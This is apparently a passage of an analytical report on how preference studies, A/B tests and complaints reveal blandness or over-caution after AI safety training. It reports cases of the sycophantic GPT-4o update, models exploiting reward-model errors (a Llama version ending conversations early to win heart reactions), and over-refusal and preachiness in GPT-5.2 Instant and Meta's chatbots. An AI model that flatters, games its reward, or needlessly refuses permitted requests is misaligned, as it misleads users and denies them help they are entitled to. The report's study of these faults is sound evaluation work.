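Flow-GRPO reached the highest preference score but lost three quarters of its style coverage. It drew nearly the same face for prompts that described different people, and used the same visual style even when the prompt asked for dim lighting or black and white. D²-Align, which corrects for biases in the reward, improved the preference score and all four measures of variety, so raising the preference score doesn't have to reduce variety.

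A program computes the preference score. Three of the four methods raised this score, but they were trained on it, so the increase is not evidence that people liked the pictures more. Chen and colleagues observed that HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy, heavily rendered images that human evaluators would mark down.

The researchers also asked 20 people which model best delivered the requested variety in 80 sets of images. For light and colour, people chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. People noticed the collapse when they saw whole sets and were asked about variety. But part of what they noticed was failure to follow the prompts, which specified styles and lighting. A careful rater could spot a colourful picture that should have been black and white without seeing the rest of the set, but would need to see several pictures to notice the repeated face.

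### Who notices bland writing

Judgments of writing depend heavily on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three now-old AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Two groups compared the passages blind: 28 readers with the same training as the human writers, and 516 college-educated general readers.

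The trained readers chose the AI passage for writing quality in roughly 27% of comparisons, and the general readers chose it in roughly 57%. (The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82.) A developer who hired only general readers would have concluded that the AI wrote better, and hiring more of them would have made that conclusion look more certain. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers.

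The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. Trained readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%. An automated detector recognised 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Clichés explained only about 16% of the trained readers' earlier dislike of passages that the detector recognised. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern in majority verdicts. The gap between expert and general readers on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning, possibly because it removed the stylistic tics that experts had used to recognise AI text.

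These results suggest that trained readers are better at detecting blandness and verbal tics. They don't show that safety training caused either, because the studies compare AI with human writers rather than two checkpoints of one model. Trained readers might also have recognised AI prose and marked it down for that reason. General readers' preferences also reflect their own tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader, one made up largely of lay readers who value accessible, linguistically rich text. A company whose customers are mostly such readers has to decide whether to judge quality by their taste or by that of trained readers.

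Experts also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. Their agreement on whether a whole text was "slop", a popular name for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI, was close to chance, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. But when they highlighted the problem passages in the articles, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's. Texts with more highlights were also more likely to be labeled slop. A developer looking for blandness will therefore probably learn more from marked passages than from overall verdicts.

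People who often use chatbots for writing are better at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to sort 60 articles into human-written and AI-written. The five who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. The other four did little better than guessing, identifying 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeling about half of the human ones, but they felt almost as confident.

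The frequent users relied on overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", predictable structures and vaguely optimistic endings. None of these is remarkable in a single article, and people recognise them as habits only after reading many AI texts. A frequent user can therefore spot a pattern in one answer that a newcomer would need dozens of answers to see. This knowledge may not always transfer between models. One of the five, who had never used Claude, mislabelled 30% of the human articles as AI-written in a test with Claude's writing, after mislabelling none in the first test, although others who were new to Claude did well. The study tested whether people could identify AI authorship, which is related to noticing blandness but different from it.

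Using AI more often doesn't seem to change what people say they want from it. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described their preferred AI behaviour in 2023. By 2025, the share using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still fitted. Some may have agreed only because the description was their own.

People can also discover faults later that they missed on first reading. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate their chatbot conversations immediately, and again when a browser extension detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Across 71 follow-ups, ratings of trust changed, mostly downwards, and participants often said they had checked other sources in the meantime. The evidence is thin because the result only just reached significance (p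 = 0.045) and people rated six qualities, so the chance of at least one such result by luck was about one in four if the ratings were independent. Still, an ordinary preference study ends before people have acted on the chatbot's answers, so it can't record faults they find only afterwards.

Developers also need to act on what good raters tell them. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update even though its expert testers had doubts about it. The problem with that update did not come from safety training.

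### Length, formatting and public votes

Safety training can make answers longer by adding warnings, and a rater may mistake the extra text for thoroughness. Direct evidence about people is limited. The two human raters in Soumik's small test preferred markdown only slightly. Shaib and colleagues cite research in which reward models overvalued length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models typically learn from human choices, but they can exaggerate a slight human preference, so their biases may not match people's.

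Presentation probably influences raters most when they can't check the content. In a survey of training data in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) notes that people often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a reliable signal. A developer can reduce the influence of presentation by asking raters to judge it separately from content.

Public voting leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect far more judgments than most companies could buy, on prompts that visitors choose themselves. They convert the votes into ratings, typically with a formula like this:

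chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

On that scale, a 49% win rate is a difference of only seven points. A drop that small would also be weak evidence about the effects of safety training, because the leaderboard compares released models, which differ in many other ways. Voters see only one answer from each model, so more votes wouldn't reveal a loss of diversity. Most voters probably judge prose more like the general readers in Chakrabarty's study than like the trained writers.

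### Faults that nobody had defined

The best argument for preference studies is that people notice problems that no metric measures. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, editors labelled texts as slop, and relevance, information density and tone were the strongest predictors of that label across all the texts. The researchers found no reliable automatic measure for several important qualities, and combinations of standard text metrics predicted the editors' labels poorly. Language models did no better, even with the editors' full guide. GPT-5 labelled 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and found only 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop.

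This advantage depends on letting raters explain their judgments. A developer can see from a 47% win rate that something is wrong, but learns what to fix from a comment that every email now ends with the same cheerful offer of help. Russell and colleagues collected a paragraph of explanation with every judgment and turned their experts' explanations into a guide to AI prose.

The researchers then gave the guide to two language models, GPT-4o and o1, to see whether the experts' knowledge could be automated. On articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, the guide raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 57% to 80% but lowered o1's from 40% to 13%. When o1-pro was instructed to sound human, GPT-4o with the guide caught only 3% of its articles, while a majority of the five human experts identified all of them.

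## What do A/B tests and usage data reveal?

An A/B test records what people do when they use a model for their own purposes, often over several days, whereas raters in a preference study may judge answers to questions they didn't ask. A parent who gets the same bedtime story four nights in a row may stop using the model, so an A/B test can in principle detect a loss of diversity that raters miss when they see one answer at a time. But people's behaviour depends on many things besides answer quality.

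### How a test runs

In an A/B test, the developer randomly divides users into groups, called arms. One arm keeps the current model and another gets the new one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a typical arrangement at RedNote, a Chinese social media app. A program turned each user's ID into a random-looking number and used it to pick the arm, so each user stayed with the same version. Each experimental arm got 10% of the traffic, and all versions ran at the same time.

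An A/B test needs to run both versions of a model at the same time because usage also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, every measure of use declined in every group. A developer who had released a safety fine-tune in week three and compared usage before and after might have blamed the fine-tune for a decline that would have happened without it.

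ChatGPT's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Usage patterns can include regenerated answers, rephrased prompts and return visits. All of these signals are ambiguous:

| Signal | Effect of a worse model | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
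| Thumbs-down | More answers get one | People also mark down refusals that were correct |
| Side-by-side choice | People pick the old model more often | People may pick the more flattering answer |
| Regenerated answer | People ask for another attempt more often | People who want several ideas use the same button |
| Rephrased prompt | People repeat requests in new words | A fall can mean that people gave up |
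| Return visits | People come back less often | A person with a solved problem may not need to return |

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe seven-day tests of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used two main measures:

breadth = average over all users of (periods with any use ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total use ÷ number of users with any use

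With daily periods, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 0.43 to breadth. Depth can rise when a model drives people away. Suppose 50 light users send 2 messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, for an average of 11. If the new model's greeting puts off 20 light users before they write anything, the average rises to 13.25, even though total messages fall from 1,100 to 1,060. Breadth would also fall, so a developer needs to look at both measures.

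### How many ratings a small change takes

Suppose a safety fine-tune raises the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-down from 2.0% to 2.1%, a difference of 0.001. The average rate is 2.05%, so the variance is 0.0205 × 0.9795, or about 0.0201. By the usual sample-size rule, doubled because both arms have sampling error, each arm needs 2 × 7.85 × 0.0201 ÷ 0.001², or about 315,000 rated answers. If users rate one answer in a hundred, each arm has to produce about 31.5 million answers.

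The largest products can easily collect this many answers. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, according to The Information, so a test arm with 5% of them would need less than one answer per person. A business that serves 10,000 answers a day would need about 17 years to collect enough for both arms.

More data doesn't make the raters representative. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* warns that people who leave thumbs ratings differ from users as a whole. Other reactions are even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's AI assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they are little help in detecting a worse summary or a wrong date.

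Han and colleagues found that people whose share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who dislike a product for other reasons may also rate it harshly.

Ratings are especially hard to interpret after safety training. Han and colleagues observed that users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one, and that a model trained to predict heart reactions penalized valid refusals. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of ordinary answers and 20% of correct refusals. If correct refusals rise from 1.0% to 1.5% of answers, the overall thumbs-down rate goes up by 0.005 × 0.18, or 0.09 percentage points. This is almost as large as the increase in the earlier example, even though quality on benign prompts has not dropped. A developer can avoid mistaking extra refusals for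 lower quality by counting ratings on benign prompts separately.

### A loss in 5% of the traffic

A loss confined to 5% of answers changes the overall average by only a twentieth as much as the same loss across all answers. Because the sample needed depends on the inverse square of the difference, detecting the loss in the average takes 20², or 400, times as many observations. A developer that examines only the affected answers needs no more of them than for a general loss, but must collect 20 times the traffic to get them. *Zero to Hero* (2021) reports the matching gain in precision: when a change affects 5% of users, analysing only those users cuts the variance of the estimated overall effect about twentyfold.

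Suppose questions about medication make up 5% of rated answers, and safety training doubles their thumbs-down rate from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, which takes 315,000 rated answers per arm to detect. Among medication questions alone, about 1,140 are enough, and they arrive with some 23,000 ratings of all kinds. (The saving is about 276-fold instead of 400-fold because the variance is larger at the higher rate.)

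The developer has to know which kinds of prompt to examine in an A/B test, and a shadow experiment, a method Microsoft describes, can help. The current and new models both answer the same live prompt, but the user sees only the current model's answer. The developer can then check which kinds of prompt draw more refusals or warnings from the new model and track those in the A/B test. A shadow experiment can't measure thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or return visits for the new model, because users don't see its answers.

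### Several ratings from one person

The figure of 315,000 assumes that every rating is independent, but one irritable user may give ten thumbs-downs in a day. If each user rates m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the number of answers needed grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the 315,000 becomes 693,000.

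Users differ in how often they use a product, so Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, estimate the variance from each user's totals. In their worked example, the simple formula gave a sample size of 1,440 sessions and the corrected one gave 3,986. They had planned to run one real test for a week on 10% of daily traffic, but found that it needed four weeks.

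### Effects that change over time

Even a large test can mislead if it is too short. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta et al., 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with one to the Mail app. Clicks on the link rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The gain shrank each day, and the researchers concluded that people had been clicking in confusion, expecting the old page to open. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another experiment, page views spiked because a bug showed a blank page and users kept refreshing it.

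A novelty effect is extra use that fades as people get used to a change. A primacy effect is a response that grows as people learn to use the new version. Developers can measure either by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group gets the new version from the start, another switches to it later, and the third keeps the old version. After the switch, the first two groups use the same version, so any difference between them comes from how long they have used it. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs only the two groups of an ordinary A/B test and tracks how the difference between them changes over time.

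A short A/B test would also underestimate how much a loss of diversity affects usage, because the effect should grow as people see more answers. A café owner who asks for a name once a month won't discover in a seven-day test that the answers are always the same.

Retention, a long-term measure of whether users keep coming back, barely changes. *SERM* (2026) reports that in an A/B test of a search system, negative feedback fell 1.2% while 14-day retention rose only 0.036%. If half of users normally return, detecting a drop from 50% to 49.9% takes about 3.9 million users in each arm.

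### Setting the largest acceptable loss

As with preference studies, an A/B test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the new model is just as good. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how the music service Spotify guards against this mistake with non-inferiority tests. Before the A/B test, the team sets a maximum acceptable loss for some metrics, called guardrails, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

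Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the share of ratings that are thumbs-down. An A/B test with 315,000 independent ratings per arm measures a rise of 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.12. The difference is not statistically significant, but the model fails a non-inferiority test because a rise of more than 0.1 points is still plausible.

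Requiring a model to pass many guardrails also makes harmless updates more likely to fail. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a harmless update passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues show that the developer must correct for this by raising the power of each test, but doesn't have to make the 5% false-alarm standard stricter. To keep the overall power at 80%, ten guardrails need 98% power each, which takes roughly twice the data.

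A margin also allows slow decline. Ten updates could each pass while adding 0.05 points to the thumbs-down rate, raising it by half a point in total. A developer can catch this by keeping a small group of users on a much older model for comparison. The developer also has to choose the right metrics, since a guardrail on thumbs-downs won't catch a harmful change that users like.

### The flattering GPT-4o

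In April 2025, OpenAI released a worse version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after A/B tests had favoured it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had meant the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data, and it was not a safety fine-tune.

OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that A/B tests suggested the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began a full rollback.

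*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the update was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI and the employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

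The A/B test was also a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then tested the model partly on thumbs ratings. If users prefer flattery, their ratings will push the model towards it in training and also improve the model's test results.

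The comparison model was the March version, which users returned to after the rollback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described that version as too sycophantic as well. An A/B test against the previous release measures only the effect of the latest update, so it can't show how much a model has changed over several updates.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over a tester's instinct, and that OpenAI had many favourable measurements of the new model but had not measured its sycophancy. Lambert also suggests that the model may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B result may have been right about the average conversation, and OpenAI's mistake was to base its decision on that average.

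### Is engagement a measure of quality?

People often return to a tool because it works. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits matter because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A/B tests of usage have revealed faults that automated scores missed. At Meta, a reward model scored version 12 of the character chatbot higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users. In the A/B test, breadth of usage hardly changed and depth of usage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning.

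Han and colleagues' experiment shows how user approval can rise while other measures of quality fall. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions, then assigned users to them at random:

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Automated helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
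| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, because people often react to a friendly farewell with a heart. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that training maintained helpfulness. The score comes from a reward model and may exaggerate the loss, but the early goodbyes are a clear fault. The 9.7% gain is less certain than the 28% gain. The analysis treats every prompt as independent, and if repeated prompts from the same people raised the variance by 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant.

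Usage can also fall when answers improve. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically sent some questions to slower reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said this reduced the number of daily users because the models could take minutes to reply. This was not a safety change, and people may well have received better answers but decided they weren't worth waiting for.

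*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the damage could build up if a company keeps only the updates that increase return visits. This selects for anything that brings people back, including agreement, needless follow-up questions and reluctance to admit ignorance. The essay acknowledges that the effect has probably been small so far, because each test contributes only a yes or a no. Lambert reports that leading people who train model behaviour weren't thinking about retention at all. But other people may choose which version to release, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that return visits had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team by April 2025.

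### Code Orange

Six months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI faced nearly the reverse problem with GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users called it colder. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was greater than ever. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

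One reading is that ChatGPT had lost quality. A friendly, direct answer can be better than a guarded one, and users may have left because they were getting less of what they needed. OpenAI's finance chief reportedly told investors that content restrictions introduced in early August had hurt the product, though TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) describes the damage as both a decline in engagement and slower growth, which are different. The Information reports that growth recovered after two later updates made the model warmer, and that OpenAI's leaders credited those updates for the recovery.

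Alternatively, ChatGPT may have lost an appeal that was harmful. The flattering HH version had made users more likely to come back daily, so a less flattering model could be expected to have the opposite effect. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. GPT-5, the safer model, was also less bland than GPT-4o, at least in the conversations that a Stanford psychiatrist compared. The psychiatrist said that it gave advice specific to a person's condition instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline.

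Both readings could be true of different users, and other causes could explain part of the slowdown. Turley cited competition, some users were disappointed by GPT-5's abilities, and the slower reasoning models reportedly reduced the number of daily users. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in far more than safety training, and it came out in August, the same month as the restrictions. A company-wide total doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

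An experiment could. OpenAI would assign users at random to two versions of the same model, trained with and without the safety examples, and group the users by how they had used ChatGPT before the test. The two readings predict different results:

| Measurement | If quality fell | If only harmful appeal fell |
|---|---|---|
| Use by people who mainly want code, recipes or summaries | Falls | Holds steady |
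| Rephrasing and thumbs-downs on ordinary tasks | Rise | Hold steady |
| Blind expert comparisons on benign prompts | Favour the version without safety data | Come out about even |
| Use by people with long emotional conversations | May fall | Falls most |
| Those people's wellbeing some weeks later | No better, or worse | Better |

A third arm with a warm model that doesn't flatter would help show whether warmth itself was part of the lost quality. The test would need to measure wellbeing in a group of users chosen for their vulnerability. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and even a large benefit to so few people would barely change the average across all users.

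### Deployment data on other safety changes

Meta's character chatbots provide some of the most detailed published figures on over-caution in a live product. An LLM judge measured the rate of false refusals (Meta's term for over-refusal) in each of the 15 versions. On one set of internal prompts, the rate exceeded 30% in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%. On prompts from real users, it fell from over 20% to under 5% by the last version. Preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues say that over-cautious safety tuning caused some of the peaks and that later versions corrected it.

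Over the same period, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Fewer refusals may have contributed, but the versions also changed in many other ways. For example, the ability to draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in its own A/B test.

The reported pre-launch A/B tests cover only versions 2 to 4. Versions 5 and 6, where false refusals peaked, have no published usage results, so Meta's figures don't show whether the extra caution would have made users leave.

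## When do user complaints point to a real loss?

A developer can learn from an A/B test that people use a new model less. Complaints may explain why, because people describe what went wrong in their own words, including faults that nobody at the company had thought to measure. But complaints don't come from a random sample of users, most people who notice a fault never report it, and there is no comparison group still using the old model.

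### Who complains, and where

Complaints reach a developer in five main ways, and each gives too much weight to some users:

| Source | What it usually contains | Who probably counts for too much |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | A thumbs-down, sometimes with a comment | People with strong reactions |
| Support tickets | An account of the problem, with a date | Paying customers and businesses |
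| Forums and social media | Screenshots and theories about the cause | Heavy users, developers and fiction writers |
| App ratings | One to five stars and a few words | People who respond to a request for a rating |
| Corrections inside conversations | "No, I asked for 100 words" | People who expect a second attempt to help |

Forum posts about blandness often come from people who write fiction. In *Urgent Feedback*, a post on a Google forum, a member of the furry roleplay community blames safety rules for Gemini's "boring-ness". Another creative writer, in the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, calls the tool "dry, constrained, and predictable". Violent or romantic scenes are closer to what safety systems try to block than spreadsheet formulas are, so these writers are likely to notice excess caution early. But their experience is a poor guide to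 the average answer.

App ratings contain much less detail. ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini*, a page of store statistics, shows that 83% of the app's Google Play ratings had five stars and 6% had one star in late May 2026. Recent reviews included "good", "excellent working" and one that was only the reviewer's name. A one-star rating may be about the price, the layout or a failed login.

Developers should track complaints per active user, because a fast-growing app will probably get more complaints each month even if it doesn't change. Gemini's Android app, for example, gained 146 million installs in four weeks in the summer of 2026, according to AppGoblin's *Google Gemini*.

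### Finding dissatisfaction in conversation logs

Many people never press a feedback button but do tell the chatbot that it got something wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' replies into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, asking for clarification and praising the answer. The researchers found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the conversations they labelled by hand. They then used a language model to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from about a million chats.

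A developer can compare the number of unhappy replies per conversation across model versions. That number will also include replies from users who changed their minds or worded their request badly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to train models on this kind of feedback and found that its usefulness depended largely on the quality of the user's original prompt.

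Mistakes by the program that labels the replies make a decline look smaller. If t is the true share of unhappy conversations:

measured rate = (share of unhappy conversations caught × t) + (share of other conversations flagged by mistake × (1 − t))

Suppose the program catches 70% of unhappy conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the true share of unhappy conversations rises from 4.0% to 4.4%, the measured rate rises from 7.6% to about 7.9%, so a 10% increase looks like an increase of about 3%.

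Developers can also turn complaints into tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a ChatGPT model, reports error rates on conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong. With web access, the new model made 22.5% fewer errors than earlier models, and without it, 9.6% fewer. A test like this can exaggerate progress, because some of the flagged errors happened by chance and even the old model wouldn't repeat them. To avoid that bias, a developer has to rerun the old model on the same prompts instead of counting its original mistakes.

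### What a surge of complaints is worth

Suppose 10% of a developer's updates carry a real loss of quality. A surge of complaints follows 80% of those updates and 20% of the others. For 1,000 updates, the numbers are:

| | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loss | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No real loss | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 surges, or about 31%, follow a real loss. A surge is four times as likely after a bad update as after a good one, but good updates are nine times as common. A surge therefore raises the probability of a real loss from 10% to 31%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that quality fell. If safety training caused a third of the real losses, only about 10% of surges would follow a loss caused by safety training.

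In this example, the absence of a surge in complaints is more informative than a surge. Only 20 of the 740 updates without a surge (2.7%) caused a real loss. This assumes that users can notice the loss. Users can't see a loss of diversity in a single answer, so a surge might follow only a small share of the updates that cause one, and the absence of a surge would be weak evidence that diversity was preserved.

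The result also depends heavily on how often people complain about good updates. If 60% of good updates drew a surge of complaints, a surge would mean a real loss only 13% of the time. The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) shows how common complaints can be around a launch. The blog collected posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 and 2 September 2026, just after Anthropic and Google had released new models. Some users called Claude Fable 5.1 "absolutely horrendous", said an Opus model had got worse, and objected to tighter limits and a price cut that had raised their costs in practice, while others defended the models.

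Because the blog exists to document AI's failings, its selection of opinions can't show how common they were. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so its critics had used it for two days at most, which is too little time for one person to detect a small decline across many kinds of task.

### The preachy GPT-5.2 Instant

The clearest confirmed case is GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI released in December 2025 for everyday ChatGPT conversations. Less than twelve weeks later, when it announced GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that the older model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI said that the new model addressed problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow, which don't always appear in benchmarks.

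OpenAI published pairs of answers from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 to show the difference. In one pair, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2's answer opens with a statement that it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then lists what it can do instead, and only then gives the physics. GPT-5.3's answer opens with agreement and a request for details such as the weight of the arrow. In another pair, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2's answer opens with a statement that they are "not broken".

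This confirms that the complaints had a basis, but it doesn't show how common the fault was. OpenAI chose the examples itself while promoting a replacement, and it published no rates of needless refusals or moralizing for either model.

OpenAI's safety tests could not have revealed the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the score for disallowed content measures only whether an answer avoids what OpenAI's policy forbids, so a model that refuses a harmless question gets full marks. The preachier model, GPT-5.2, even scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations (55.4% to 54.1%).

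### Did safety training cause the tone?

The link to safety is fairly strong for the refusals and long preambles. OpenAI attributes the opening of the archery answer to an attempt to explain the model's "safety boundaries". Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the model builds on a training approach called safe completion, which aims to balance helpfulness and safety. This approach trains the model to give the part of an answer that safety rules allow instead of refusing outright. The archery answer has this form, since it lists the permitted help and explains the limits.

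The link is weaker for complaints about unwanted reassurance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. The company taught the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest professional care. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 then improved on tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. A model trained this way might treat an ordinary grumble about dating as a sign of distress.

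But OpenAI was also trying to make its models warmer. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Training for warmth could also produce the phrase "you're not broken". GPT-5.2 Instant also wasn't more cautious about everything, since it generally refused fewer requests for sexual text than its predecessor.

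The replacement's scores fit the safety explanation, since looser safety training should lead to both fewer warnings and lower safety scores. GPT-5.3 Instant gave fewer warnings than GPT-5.2 and, on average, scored lower on disallowed content, though higher than GPT-5.1. It did worse than GPT-5.2 on sexual content and self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with real users. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

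The update to GPT-5.3 also did more than reduce caution. On HealthBench, the model scored 4.0 percentage points higher on hedging when uncertainty was unavoidable, but 10.1 points lower on asking for context before referring people elsewhere. Needless referrals are also bland, so the update may have reduced one fault and increased a related one. Measuring how much safety training contributed would require a second GPT-5.2 Instant trained without the safety examples.

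### Missing people in Stable Diffusion 2.0

An earlier case shows that users can correctly notice a fault but mistake its cause. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and users complained that it drew people badly. The company had removed adult images from the data before training the model. This filtering had a safety purpose and affected harmless pictures, though it was not a safety fine-tune.

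Stability AI explains in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the training data improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people". The filter used a program that estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe, and it originally discarded any image with an estimated probability above 0.1. A holiday photo on a beach with an estimate of 0.3 would have been discarded, although it was probably harmless.

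Stability AI responded within weeks with version 2.1. According to the model's description on Microsoft Foundry's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, the company trained version 2.0 for 55,000 more steps with the old threshold, then for another 155,000 with a threshold of 0.98. The new threshold removes only images that the program considers almost certainly unsafe, so the beach photo would now stay. Stability AI reported better anatomy, better hands and a wider range of art styles. The company's explanation fits what users saw, but version 2.1 also had more training, so the improvement doesn't prove that the filter caused the whole loss.

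Users also noticed that the phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", which names a popular game artist, no longer worked in prompts. Some suspected that Stability AI had deliberately removed artists from the data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Version 2.0 used a new text encoder. Mostaque said the old encoder's training data had contained many artists and celebrities, but the new encoder's data did not. Two changes in the same release had therefore damaged different kinds of images.

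These complaints were unusually easy to check. Anyone could download both the old and new models and give them the same prompts.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

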